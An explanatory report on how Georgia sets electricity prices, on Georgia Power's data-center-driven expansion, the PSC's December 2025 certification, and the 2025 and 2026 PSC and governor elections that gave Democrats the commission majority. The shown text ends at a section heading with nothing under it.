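# Electricity bills, data centers and the Georgia vote in the 2026 midterms

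## How Georgia sets power prices and why data centers matter to them

On November 3, 2026, Georgia voters gave Democrats a majority on the Public Service Commission (PSC), the elected board that sets rates for Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility. They also elected a governor who had campaigned on pausing construction of data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings of computers that run artificial intelligence and other online services. Democrats had not controlled the commission for more than 20 years, according to Swartz's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026). Many observers tied the result to anger over power bills and data centers, although no Georgia ballot included a data center measure, as Hansen noted in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026).

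### A monopoly and its regulator

Most Georgians cannot choose who sells them electricity. A 1973 law, the Georgia Territorial Electric Service Act, divides the state among suppliers, and each household buys from the one assigned to its address. Georgia Power, a subsidiary of Southern Company, is the only investor-owned electric supplier in the state. The others are 42 customer-owned electric membership cooperatives (EMCs) and 52 city utilities. Together, the cooperatives and city utilities cover more land, but Georgia Power serves more people, according to *The PSC*, the Georgia Public Service Commission's guide to its own work.

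PSC regulation substitutes for the competition that the territorial law rules out. The PSC has exclusive power to decide what rates are fair and reasonable for Georgia Power, and it can inspect the company's books and take evidence under cross-examination. It has much less power over the cooperatives, whose boundary disputes it settles and whose borrowing it approves, and it does little for city utilities beyond settling boundary disputes. Cooperatives' and city utilities' own boards or city governments set what their customers pay.

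The PSC has five commissioners, who serve staggered six-year terms. Each must live in a different district, but the whole state votes on every seat, according to the statute as reproduced by FindLaw. Cooperative customers therefore help elect Georgia Power's regulators, even though those regulators don't set their rates, so a vote in a PSC race may come from someone without a Georgia Power bill. A decision requires three votes, and Democrats will have three from January 2027.

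### What a household bill pays for

The largest part of a Georgia Power bill is the base rate, which covers power plants, wires, staff and the company's profit. Households pay it as a fixed monthly charge plus a price per kilowatt-hour that is higher in summer. A separate fuel charge covers what Georgia Power spends on gas, coal and uranium, along with some of the power it buys from others, with no added profit. Storm recovery pays for repairing lines after hurricanes. Smaller items cover environmental compliance and energy-efficiency programs. The bill also includes sales tax and the franchise fees that cities collect for the use of their streets.

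While Georgia Power was building two reactors at Plant Vogtle, near Augusta, customers paid the financing costs through a separate line on their bills. That line disappeared when the second reactor started up in 2024, and the cost of the reactors themselves went into base rates. Customers saw six increases between 2023 and 2025, partly to pay for Vogtle, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What is the Georgia Public Service Commission* (2025).

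The PSC has frozen base rates through December 31, 2028, as Georgia Power acknowledged in a letter to the commission, but bills can still change because the freeze does not cover fuel or storm charges. Rates dipped slightly in mid-2026, though Krugman (2026), in *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last*, expected the dip to be short-lived. Data centers could affect either of the two main parts of a household's bill. Base rates could rise if the utility builds plants and lines for them, and the fuel charge could rise if serving them means burning more gas or paying more for it.

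How much the base rate has to bring in follows from a rule that American regulators generally apply to utilities with shareholders:

*annual revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × invested capital)*

Operating costs include wages, maintenance and taxes. Fuel is also an operating cost, but Georgia collects it separately. Depreciation pays the company back each year for part of what it spent on plants and lines. Invested capital is the part of that spending customers have not yet paid back, and the allowed return on it covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

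A hypothetical plant costs $1 billion, lasts 40 years and earns an allowed return of 8 percent. In its first year, customers owe $25 million in depreciation and $80 million in return, or $105 million in total. The return shrinks as customers pay down the capital, and after 20 years the annual charge is $65 million. Over its life, the plant costs customers about $2.6 billion. These figures leave out fuel and staff. Because customers pay the most for a plant in its early years, a utility that builds many at once has to ask for a steep rise in revenue.

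The rule also gives Georgia Power a reason to build, because it makes its profit on capital, not on gas or salaries. Lutz reported in *Southern Co. eyes $100B spending plan on natural gas, nuclear* (2026) that Southern Company has been considering a $100 billion spending plan. Regulators would allow a return on whatever part of that sum they accept as invested capital. The PSC cannot set that return at zero to please voters, because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that rates must allow a utility a return comparable to that of businesses with similar risk, enough to keep it financially sound and able to attract investors. The commission does not guarantee that the company will earn that return.

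A new plant doesn't necessarily raise bills, because new customers may share its cost. Suppose a utility sells 100 units of power and has to collect $100. Data centers add 20 units of sales. If serving them adds $15 to the required revenue, the average price falls from $1 to about 96 cents a unit; if it adds $25, the price rises to about $1.04. If the utility builds the plants and the data centers never come, existing customers have to cover the added cost alone. The PSC also decides how much of the total to collect from households, shops and industry, so household prices may not follow the average. Critics use "cost shifting" to mean that one group of customers pays for costs that another group causes. Much of the Georgia dispute is about which of these cases applies to the state.

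### From a demand forecast to a rate

A new power plant reaches a Georgia Power bill in three steps, and years can pass between the first and the last.

Price-setting begins with the integrated resource plan. A 1991 law requires Georgia Power to set out how it will meet demand over the next 20 years, and the company usually brings the PSC an updated plan every three years. The plan is based on a demand forecast, so an error in the forecast affects every later step. In October 2023 the company filed an update early because it expected so much new demand from large customers. It filed its latest full plan in January 2025.

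The next step is certification. The PSC must certify a plant before Georgia Power can start building it, and must also certify long contracts to buy power from other companies' plants. In June 2024 the utility asked for bids to fill a gap that it then estimated at 8,500 megawatts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts; one of the new Vogtle reactors, with a capacity of about 1,100 MW, supplies an estimated 500,000 homes and businesses. The bidding led to a settlement that the PSC adopted on December 30, 2025. Besides new gas plants, the package contained about 3,000 MW of batteries, 350 MW of batteries paired with solar panels, and more than 2,800 MW of purchased power, according to Georgia Power's *Stipulated agreement reached to help keep electricity affordable*. Certification doesn't change bills on the day of the vote, but it allows the utility to build the plants or buy the power and seek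 to recover the cost from customers later.

The cost of the resource plan reaches customers' bills through the rate case, which normally follows the plan on the same three-year cycle, as WABE's *How energy and electricity policy works in Georgia* explains. Georgia Power files a petition with supporting data. The new rates would take effect 30 days later if the commissioners did nothing, so they usually suspend the rates for five months while the staff studies the figures. In three rounds of hearings, the company makes its case, its opponents make theirs, and the company responds. A separate group of PSC employees, the Public Interest Advocacy Staff, represents households and small businesses. It acts much like a prosecutor and usually opposes the increase. The commissioners have six months from the filing to decide. If they miss the deadline, the utility may collect everything it asked for,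 under bond and subject to refund. Any party can appeal the decision to the Fulton County Superior Court.

Georgia Power and the PSC interrupted this cycle in 2025 by agreeing to freeze base rates, so the commission certified thousands of megawatts of capacity while their cost could not yet affect those rates. If the old schedule resumes, the next resource plan and rate case will both fall in 2028.

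Georgia Power also signs individual contracts with its largest customers, including data centers, and a January 2025 order requires it to send them to the PSC's staff for review. The company submitted one for 3,210 MW on July 27, 2026, and the contract counted as approved 30 days later, as Georgia Power (2026) told the commission. The contract's size matches that of the data center that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, plans near Savannah.

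### How large the boom is

Georgia has more than 270 data centers, Blankenship reported in *Georgia voters find solidarity in their opposition to data centers*, a broadcast for NPR. The number of buildings is a poor measure of electricity use because one campus can draw as much power as dozens of older sites. The industry measures its size in megawatts.

Metro Atlanta passed Northern Virginia, home of the world's largest cluster of data centers, in data center construction in the first half of 2026. Atlanta had 2,882 MW under construction, up 52.3 percent in a year, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), from CBRE, a real estate firm that tracks the market, ranked that total first in North America. Northern Virginia still has more finished space, about 4,500 MW to Atlanta's 1,800 MW. But Atlanta is building more than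 one and a half times what it already has, and customers have leased about 80 percent of the new space in advance. The true construction total is higher because CBRE mostly leaves out sites that technology companies build for themselves, as Hansen explained in *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (2026).

Georgia Power's own numbers are larger still. In February 2025 the company forecast that its winter peak, the highest demand it has to meet in the cold months, would grow from 16,236 MW in 2024–25 to 25,590 MW in 2031–32, a rise of more than half in seven years. In a later update, Georgia Power (2025) told the PSC that new contracts, largely for data centers, strengthened the case for more generation. The Georgia Public Service Commission Public Interest Advocacy Staff reviewed the company's forecast for its 2026 budget in written testimony.

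The forecast estimates how much power will actually be needed. The company also files a quarterly count of what customers have asked for. As of March 31, 2026, 31 large customers had committed to take 12,400 MW by the mid-2030s, according to Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026). Twenty-six were data centers, which accounted for about 95 percent of the megawatts. Twenty-one of the 31 projects had broken ground, and ten of those were already online. In October 2023, commitments totaled 3,600 MW.

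Georgia Power gained another 3,200 MW of commitments in April. Blackridge Research's *Georgia Power Seeks PSC Approval for Up to 6,000 MW* puts the later total at about 15,600 MW from 32 customers, which suggests that a single customer, probably OpenAI, added the whole amount. The commitments now nearly equal the entire winter peak of 2024–25. Demand will not necessarily double, because the commitments run to the mid-2030s and a data center may never draw all the power it reserves. But the commitments help explain why Georgia Power has returned to the PSC for up to 6,000 MW of additional capacity so soon after the 2025 certifications. Southern Company's executives said in July that customers had already claimed all the capacity it had said it needed the year before, Swartz reported in *Southern Company’s data center pipeline keeps filling up* (2026).

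Georgia Power's "pipeline" of possible projects, a much larger figure sometimes cited in the debate, deserves less weight. It stood at 76,200 MW in March 2026, more than four times the utility's winter peak, but it includes developers who are still comparing sites and may build in another state or not at all. In the third quarter of 2025, Utility Dive reported, 14,300 MW of projects dropped out of the pipeline, about twice as much as came in. The number of committed customers rose from 26 to 28 in the same quarter, so the shrinking pipeline did not mean that firm demand was falling.

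Data centers now use far less power than any of these figures. Lutz (2026), in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*, put the data centers already running at about 1.2 gigawatts, compared with 17 gigawatts under contract across Southern Company's utilities, which also serve Alabama and Mississippi. Most of the demand Georgia Power is building for does not exist yet.

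## The 2025 and 2026 elections: candidates, money and results

Democrats won their PSC majority in two elections a year apart. In November 2025 they took two seats from Republican incumbents in a low-turnout special election. In November 2026 they held one of those seats and gained a third, and also won the governorship and every other statewide race.

### The 2025 special elections

Before 2025, Georgians had last voted for a utility regulator in 2020. Black residents of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, had sued the state, arguing that statewide voting for every seat diluted Black votes. A federal court order halted the 2022 PSC elections while the case, *Rose v. Raffensperger*, was pending, and the race due in 2024 did not take place either. Commissioners whose terms had expired stayed in office. After a judge dismissed the suit in early 2025, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger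 called special elections for two of the five seats.

Both incumbents were Republicans. Tim Echols had been due to face voters in 2022. Fitz Johnson had never won a PSC election. Governor Brian Kemp appointed him in 2021, and the court order then cancelled his first race. By the time people voted, the six rate increases that the all-Republican commission had approved were adding a combined $43 a month to the average household's bill, Swartz reported.

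A 2024 state law set a new election calendar to return the PSC to staggered six-year terms. The 2025 winner in District 2 would serve until the end of 2030, but the winner in District 3 would serve only one year and so had to start campaigning again almost at once. Districts 3 and 5 would vote in 2026, and Districts 1 and 4 in 2028.

Peter Hubbard, the Democrat and nonprofit founder who won the District 3 seat, finished second in the June primary, with 33 percent to 46 percent for Keisha Waites, a former Atlanta city councilor. He then beat her in the July runoff. In District 2, Alicia Johnson ran unopposed for the Democratic nomination to face Echols.

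Democrats campaigned mainly on the cost of power and Republicans on keeping the grid reliable. Democrats were already raising the issue of data centers. In *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, Goldman (2025) reports Hubbard's complaint that big technology companies were getting "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much higher rates. Endorsements did not always follow party lines. The Georgia AFL-CIO and several construction unions, including electrical workers' locals, backed Echols, the Republican, while the Sierra Club and Georgia Conservation Voters backed Alicia Johnson.

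Alicia Johnson beat Echols by 980,470 votes to 582,400, and Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson by 982,156 to 578,474, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025). An audit changed no candidate's total by more than two votes. The margins were 25.5 and 25.9 percentage points. Fortune (2025) reported that they were the largest for Democrats in a statewide Georgia race in more than 20 years, and that the wins were the party's first for a state-level office since 2006.

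The electorate was unusual, though. Georgians cast 1.58 million ballots, about 30 percent as many as in the 2024 presidential election. The PSC seats were the only statewide contests, so people had an extra reason to turn out in cities with municipal elections, such as Atlanta, which was choosing a mayor. Turnout was especially low in strongly Republican areas. Hubbard and Johnson carried 22 counties that Donald Trump had won a year earlier, but because so many Republicans stayed home, this is weak evidence that people there had changed sides.

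The winners had little immediate effect on policy. Echols and Fitz Johnson kept their seats until the end of the year, so they were still on the PSC when it approved Georgia Power's large expansion in December 2025. In 2026 the two new commissioners tried to have the PSC reconsider that expansion, but they failed because three Republicans opposed them.

### The 2026 contest for the majority

Most voters had historically treated PSC races as an afterthought, according to *PSC races that could affect your Georgia Power bill* (Kann and Swartz, 2026). In 2026, ten candidates filed for two seats. Democrats had to win both to take control of the commission from Republicans.

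District 5 had no incumbent on the ballot. Tricia Pridemore, the Republican who held the seat, ran for Congress instead and lost in the primary. She left the PSC in September and now works for a company that builds data centers, according to Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*. Josh Tolbert, an engineer, won the Republican nomination in a runoff with about 60 percent of the vote. Shelia Edwards, a business owner, won the Democratic nomination over two rivals. She had also been the party's nominee in one of the PSC races that the court order stopped in 2022.

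Fitz Johnson won the Republican nomination in District 3 by 3,042 votes out of more than 776,000, setting up a rematch with Hubbard. He had survived a challenge to his eligibility from people who said he lived in Cobb County, outside the district. A judge let him run because he owned a house in Fulton County and intended to keep it as his legal residence, even though he did not sleep there. In October he declined to attend a debate in Atlanta, where Hubbard argued for lower utility bills (Maurer, 2026, *Hubbard challenges absent PSC rival in Atlanta debate*). He had also skipped the Atlanta Press Club's debate a year earlier.

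The Democrats opposed the expansion that the PSC had approved to serve data centers. The subject stayed in the news over the summer as Georgia Power announced the OpenAI project near Savannah and then released a heavily redacted contract. Critics complained of secrecy, and Sanders reported that prices, service terms and construction costs were all blacked out. The contests still looked close in a Quantus Insights poll of 815 likely voters that ended on August 1. Hubbard led by one point and Edwards by two, with a fifth of voters undecided in each race.

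### Outside money and advertising

Outside groups put more than $5 million into the two PSC races, an unprecedented amount, according to Swartz. Pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million of it supporting Tolbert, to keep the commission in Republican hands. Backing Tolbert made sense because Fitz Johnson had just lost to Hubbard by 26 points, and Tolbert could save the majority without Johnson by winning an open seat.

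Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democratic candidates. They may not have spent all of it, and some may have gone to races outside the PSC, so the two sides' totals are not strictly comparable. Based on the available figures, the industry side had more money and concentrated it on one candidate.

The climate groups argued that fossil fuels were driving up power bills through the cost of power plants and gas pipelines. This differs slightly from the argument about data centers, because a voter could accept it without having a view on who should pay for data centers. The two arguments overlap in Georgia, where Georgia Power is building gas plants largely to serve data centers.

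Business groups also advertised for data centers directly. On September 14 the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, which had endorsed the Republican candidate for governor that month, launched a six-figure ad campaign. In a 30-second spot showing happy children and busy employees, the Chamber promised "a stronger tax base without burdening families," along with better schools, reliable service and opportunities for workers. It emphasized the industry's local benefits, while the Democrats and their allies talked about the monthly bill.

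The effect of the industry money is hard to determine. Tolbert lost, but did about one point better than Fitz Johnson. That difference could easily be because Johnson was running against a sitting commissioner who had already beaten him, and Tolbert was not.

### The governor's race

Georgia held no referendum on data centers, so the race for governor was the closest voters came to choosing between data center policies. The two nominees openly disagreed about whether to stop new construction.

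Lawmakers of both parties began the 2026 session with proposals that ranged from a moratorium to a rollback of Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers, but they passed none of them. A state report had estimated that the breaks would cost $2.5 billion in revenue in 2026 alone, according to Bunch (2026), in *Where they stand*. Ruwa Romman, a Democratic state representative who was then running for governor, proposed the moratorium bill. She wanted to give officials time to measure water use, energy consumption and actual revenue instead of relying on projections, according to Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers*. Other Democrats at that stage preferred to promise that technology companies would pay their own costs.

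Keisha Lance Bottoms, the former Atlanta mayor who became the Democratic nominee, called for a statewide pause on developing and building new data centers while officials studied the effects on electric bills, local utilities and surrounding communities. She described the pause as an "opportunity to reassess" and argued that the state had not been forthright about the likely impact of the data centers.

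Rick Jackson, the billionaire businessman whom Republicans nominated, opposed a statewide pause. He said that each new project should meet five conditions before going ahead:

- local support, with residents having the final say;
- an analysis of its financial benefits;
- full payment of the costs associated with its utility use;
- a transparency agreement covering its operations;
- strict environmental standards.

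Neither nominee defended the existing arrangements. Bottoms's plan would stop new projects across Georgia until the state finished its study, while Jackson's would let each county decide whether to accept a data center. His third condition also addressed the fear of cost shifting, so both platforms offered something to voters worried mainly about their power bills. Meanwhile, Kemp, the outgoing Republican governor, was increasing his support for the industry.

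The campaigns spent less time on these differences than on each other's pasts. On September 14, in Marietta, Bottoms called on Jackson to divest from every data center project he was involved in. Jackson was an investor in a major Texas project. According to Bluestein (2026), in *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry*, his state financial disclosure listed him as head of Datahub Developers LLC, and public records tied that company to a site in rural northeast Texas where a very large campus was under development. Residents there had formed a group, No Bowie County Data Centers, to fight projects linked to the company.

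Jackson answered that the investment gave him firsthand knowledge of the industry. He demanded that Bottoms name the clients she had consulted for, and a campaign spokesperson called her a "two-faced, double-talking politician." Bottoms said she would publish her client list when Jackson released his records.

In 2018, when Bottoms was mayor, she also led Atlanta's economic development authority as it approved a seven-figure tax break for Coda, an office and retail complex at Georgia Tech that includes a high-performance computing center. Her campaign said Coda was nothing like the campuses now proposed across Georgia. Bluestein largely confirmed this, since the computing center fits inside an office building and is far smaller. Still, the vote shows that she once supported a public subsidy for a project of this general kind. Jackson's interest was larger and current. A campus in Texas draws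 no power from Georgia's plants and gave him no evident stake in Georgia's rates, but he was asking to regulate an industry he had money in.

Axios reported that one of the biggest data centers planned in Georgia is being built on land owned by the father of Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor. Jones lost the primary for governor to Jackson.

### The returns

Turnout passed 4 million, a record for a midterm in Georgia, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia breaks midterm voter turnout record* (2026). Statesboro Herald's *It's official* (2026) reported that Raffensperger certified the results on November 20, after what he called the largest statewide risk-limiting audit in the state's history. Such an audit checks a sample of paper ballots against the machine count. Democrats won all 11 partisan statewide races, for the U.S. Senate seat and ten state offices.

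| Office | Democrat | Republican | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate | Jon Ossoff, 2,469,059 | Mike Collins, 1,713,673 | 18.1 |
| PSC District 3 | Peter Hubbard, 2,340,871 | Fitz Johnson, 1,809,600 | 12.8 |
| Lieutenant governor | Josh McLaurin, 2,332,730 | Greg Dolezal, 1,835,227 | 11.9 |
| Secretary of state | Penny Brown Reynolds, 2,323,906 | Tim Fleming, 1,849,034 | 11.4 |
| Attorney general | Tanya Miller, 2,322,364 | Brian Strickland, 1,858,115 | 11.1 |
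| PSC District 5 | Shelia Edwards, 2,299,962 | Josh Tolbert, 1,856,574 | 10.7 |
| Labor commissioner | Nikki Porcher, 2,271,896 | Bárbara Rivera Holmes, 1,885,766 | 9.3 |
| School superintendent | Lydia Powell, 2,278,023 | Richard Woods, 1,891,982 | 9.3 |
| Governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms, 2,273,918 | Rick Jackson, 1,910,926 | 8.7 |
| Insurance commissioner | Keisha Waites, 2,260,907 | John King, 1,902,249 | 8.6 |
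| Agriculture commissioner | Katherine Juhan-Arnold, 2,244,295 | Tyler Harper, 1,923,456 | 7.7 |

Hubbard had the widest margin of any candidate for state office, and Edwards came fifth of the ten. But Democrats also won by 8 to 12 points in contests for offices that have nothing to do with electricity, including the one for agriculture commissioner, where the Republican was an incumbent. Any account of why the PSC changed hands has to start from the fact that everything else on the ballot did too. (The new insurance commissioner, Waites, is the candidate Hubbard beat in the 2025 runoff.)

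Hubbard's two races against Fitz Johnson also show how unusual the 2025 electorate was. Hubbard more than doubled his vote in 2026, but Johnson more than tripled his, and Hubbard's lead fell by half, from 25.9 points to 12.8. Of the roughly 2.6 million votes the two men gained, Hubbard took 52 percent and Johnson 48. The larger electorate still favored Democrats, but by much less. Few voters skipped the PSC races in 2026. Each drew about 4.15 million votes, less than 1 percent below the total for governor.

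Bottoms won comfortably but ran behind most of the Democratic ticket. Bluestein, Lamm and Minshew (2026) pointed out in *Behind the collapse of the Republican coalition in Georgia* that she received nearly 200,000 fewer votes than Ossoff. Jackson received about 197,000 more than Collins, the Republican candidate for Senate, and the total vote in the two races was almost identical. So about 200,000 people must have voted for Ossoff for the Senate and for Jackson, who opposed a pause, for governor. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with data centers, since the two races had different candidates and Ossoff was an incumbent.

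The Democratic gains reached well beyond Atlanta. Bluestein and colleagues found that Ossoff improved on Kamala Harris's 2024 result in all 159 counties and won a dozen that Trump had carried. In Whitfield County in northwest Georgia, the Republican lead shrank from 44 points to 13. Bottoms and Ossoff both won Fayette County, an affluent suburb south of Atlanta. Republican candidates drew fewer votes than in 2022 even though total turnout rose.

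Democrats did less well in contests decided by district. They won a narrow majority in the state House, their first in 22 years, but Republicans kept the state Senate by one seat. Republicans also held nine of Georgia's 14 U.S. House seats.

News outlets disagreed about how long Democrats had been out of power at the PSC. Rocha (2026), in *Democrats gain control of Georgia board that regulates utilities*, put it at 20 years. Jones (2026), in *Democrats flip control of Georgia utility commission for first time in decades*, and DiRienzo (2026), in *Democrats win Georgia utility board seats after data center backlash*, put it at 30. The 30-year figure is right for the majority, which Democrats last held in the mid-1990s. The 20-year figure is roughly how long they had gone without any seat on the commission. They kept a minority of the seats for about a decade after losing the majority, and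 a Democrat last won a PSC race in 2000, for a six-year term. From the end of that term until January 2026, every commissioner was a Republican.

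## The case that households will pay for data centers

Peter Hubbard compares Georgia Power's expansion to a mortgage that a family takes out to build an addition for a new roommate, the technology industry. If the AI boom ends in ten years or the data centers find a cheaper state, he said in December 2025, "the roommate moves out, but the mortgage doesn't go away" (Fortune, 2025). The director of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, expects Shelia Edwards to make data center developers "pay their own way" (Rawe, *Georgia Voters Flip the PSC, Electing Peter Hubbard and Shelia Edwards*). Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters, which campaigned for both Hubbard and Edwards, said the commission's decisions "directly affect household budgets" (Fortune, *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time*, 2026).

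The critics' best evidence comes from the PSC's own staff, who advised against most of the expansion five weeks before the commissioners approved all of it.

### The December 2025 certification

On July 30, 2025, Georgia Power asked the PSC to certify 26 power plants, battery projects and purchase contracts totaling 9,885 MW. The company would own 15 of them, totaling 7,065 MW. Five new gas units at Plants Bowen, Wansley and McIntosh account for 3,692 MW. GPB News (2025) put the new gas turbines at about 6,000 MW, but that figure apparently includes 2,125 MW that Georgia Power will buy from existing gas plants.

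Most of the power is for new large customers such as data centers, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). The commission gave no percentage, and the public version of its staff's testimony redacts the data centers' share of demand growth. Georgia Power said that some of the capacity would replace expiring contracts and provide backup.

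The staff's financial witnesses, Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025), put the company's own capital investment at $20 billion in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*. With the company's return included, customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the life of the plants and batteries. That range excludes the large investment in transmission lines that new data centers would need. St. John reports in *Georgia’s lame-duck utility commission OKs massive, pricey gas buildout* that Georgia Power gave investors a lower capital figure, $16.3 billion. The staff's $20 billion may be higher because it includes property tax and financing costs during construction.

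The best-known number from the case is an extra $20 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Newsome and colleagues estimated that by 2031 the new resources would add $3.4 billion a year to what Georgia Power has to collect, compared with about $7.5 billion from base rates in 2024. They divided the $3.4 billion by forecast sales of 165.7 million megawatt-hours and got about $20 per megawatt-hour, or per 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

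The $20 figure is only a rough guide to household bills, although St. John described it as the increase that the staff expected. The calculation spreads the cost evenly over every unit of electricity sold, including those that Georgia Power hopes to sell to data centers. It leaves out what the data centers would contribute toward the plants and lines that customers already pay for, so the net effect on households could be smaller than $20. It could also be larger if the data centers were not built there.

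The estimates also assume that Georgia Power will build on time and on budget, but the staff saw a significant chance that it would not. The Vogtle reactors were seven years late and cost more than double their original $14 billion budget, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise if PSC approves data center buildout* (2025). Only one of the company's battery projects was operating when the staff testified, and it had opened a year late.

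The staff recommended that the PSC certify 3,125 MW of the requested capacity, enough to serve customers with signed contracts. They recommended approving another 4,298 MW only if Georgia Power signed more large customers by March 16, 2026, and rejecting the remaining 2,463 MW, the most expensive projects.

On December 10, the day the final hearings began, Georgia Power and the PSC staff announced a settlement that certified all 9,885 MW. In return, the company guaranteed that revenue from large customers would put at least $8.50 a month of downward pressure on a typical household bill in 2029, 2030 and 2031, even if the expected data centers did not materialize. It also agreed not to ask for a higher certified cost on any project until six months before the project's scheduled completion. Robert Trokey, who runs the PSC's electric section and had called most of the request speculative in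 November, testified that the settlement addressed the staff's main concern.

The commissioners voted 5–0 for the settlement on December 19, as protesters chanted, and issued the written order on December 30. Jason Shaw, the chairman, promised that data centers "or, if necessary, Georgia Power itself" would pay for the new infrastructure. Two of the five commissioners had just lost their seats, and the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy had asked to postpone the decision until January 20, after the newly elected Democrats took office. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* records that Shaw refused, although the statutory deadline was not until March 16.

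### Plants for customers who may not come

The staff's forecasting witnesses found that contracts under the PSC's new large-load rules backed only about 1,900 MW of the request. Nearly 70 percent of the request had no contract at all (Trokey, Drugan and Pol, 2025, *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*). Since late 2023, 135 data center projects had entered Georgia Power's pipeline and 33 had left it, removing 11,332 MW of possible demand. Of those 33, 16 were canceled and three had only shrunk below the size that the company tracks. Some of the data centers that opened were using less power than Georgia Power had forecast.

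The forecasts also gave the staff reason for doubt. Between October 2023 and September 2025, Georgia Power cut its forecast of the 2027 winter peak by about 1,400 MW and raised its forecast for 2031 by about 3,200 MW. Demand was falling short of earlier forecasts in the years close enough to check, while the company was using larger forecasts for later years to justify new plants.

Greenlink Analytics and Science for Georgia, two outside groups, ran their own simulations, and demand reached Georgia Power's projection in only 0.22 percent of them, GPB News reported. The groups used public information and lacked the confidential deals included in Georgia Power's model, so their result is weak evidence of how likely the projection was. The staff had access to those deals and still thought the forecast was too high.

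Once the commission certifies a plant, it gives up much of its power to protect customers from the cost. The staff's lawyers advised that the PSC cannot later stop the utility from charging customers for a certified plant merely because nobody needs it. It can refuse spending above the certified amount, or costs that result from imprudence, fraud or concealment. The PSC has said it would have time to alter or reverse the certifications if contracts fell through. But Jennifer Whitfield of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents several groups in PSC cases, told St. John that Georgia Power could still recover whatever it had spent by then.

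The staff had suggested that if the PSC wanted to certify more than contracts supported, Georgia Power should have to agree not to seek recovery of the cost until the demand arrived, and to absorb any financing costs from a delay. Pawluk (2025), a staff attorney, had made a similar proposal in July, under which the company could have sold power on the open market in the meantime and kept the proceeds. The December order includes neither condition. It relies on the $8.50 guarantee, which lasts three years, while the staff listed the new gas plants with a life of 45 years.

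Georgia Power answers that the demand is real. By November 2025 its committed customers accounted for 11,000 MW, and it had signed nearly 2,000 MW of contracts in six months, according to Now Habersham's *Georgia Power’s data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings*. The company also said it could delay construction or find new customers if some dropped out. Commitments kept growing in 2026, and Southern Company reported that customers had claimed all of the new capacity, which makes it much less likely that the plants will open with nobody to serve. The critics' worry about the 2030s and 2040s remains, because a customer can use less power than it reserved or leave when its contract ends.

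### Plants and lines that everyone shares

Households could pay for data centers even if every planned one opens on schedule, depending on how the PSC divides the cost of shared power plants. Regulators usually divide it with a formula based on how much power each class of customer uses, especially when demand is highest. That formula may assign data centers a smaller share of the cost than their share of the growth in demand.

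In March 2025, Martin and Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative published *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a general account of the problem that reviews nearly 50 regulatory proceedings about rates for data centers. They explain that utilities have traditionally spread the cost of new plants over all customers, on the premise that everybody benefits when a society uses more electricity. That premise is harder to defend when a few very large companies account for the growth. Utilities also have a reason to attract those companies with low rates, because they profit from building new plants and lines.

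Harvard's summary of the paper is inconsistent about how certain this is. It says in one passage that rate structures "are now forcing" the public to pay for data centers' infrastructure, and in another that they "could be" transferring the cost. The weaker wording is easier to defend for Georgia, because Martin and Peskoe describe ways in which rates can shift costs but do not measure how much a Georgia Power household has paid.

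Patty Durand, who founded the nonprofit Georgians for Affordable Energy, argues that Georgia Power has revealed a plan to spread the construction cost of its new gas plants across everyone's rates. In *Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers’ power bills*, Durand (2026) describes a state Senate hearing in February 2026 at which the committee chair asked a senior company executive whether data centers were making large down payments on the plants. By her account, the executive said no, because "the bulk system can be enjoyed by all customers." The remark suggests that Georgia Power regards the plants as shared property. But a data center that makes no down payment could still cover its share through its monthly bills, so the answer does not show how the PSC will divide the cost in 2028.

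Durand raises the same question about a loan package that the U.S. Department of Energy announced that month, which includes about $22 billion for Georgia Power. The department said the loans would save customers money, but no data center is committed to repaying them. Senate Bill 34, which would have kept utilities from spreading data centers' grid costs over all customers, failed in both 2025 and 2026. Durand blames Republican leaders in the Senate for blocking it.

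The $8.50 guarantee also depends on how the PSC divides these costs. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy says the model behind it assigns large customers only part of the cost of the new resources. The group compares the $8.50 with the staff's $20 and concludes that bills will rise, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The $20 is an average cost before counting data centers' contributions to existing costs, while the $8.50 depends on revenue from large customers and the share of costs charged against it. Subtracting one from the other may count some costs twice. The group has a stronger objection to Georgia Power's description of the $8.50 as "savings" of $102 a year. The order requires only downward pressure, so a household's bill could rise even if Georgia Power keeps its promise.

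Durand also cites Georgia's industrial rates, which she says are below the national average, as one reason that data centers are coming while households face higher prices. Factories generally pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, partly because they take power at high voltage and need fewer local lines, so a low industrial rate is not by itself evidence of a subsidy. State averages also combine data centers with many other businesses. Finding a subsidy would require comparing what data centers pay with what it costs to serve them, and the public cannot see their contracts.

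Georgia Power maintains that revenue from data centers will more than pay for the infrastructure they need.

### Contracts the public cannot read

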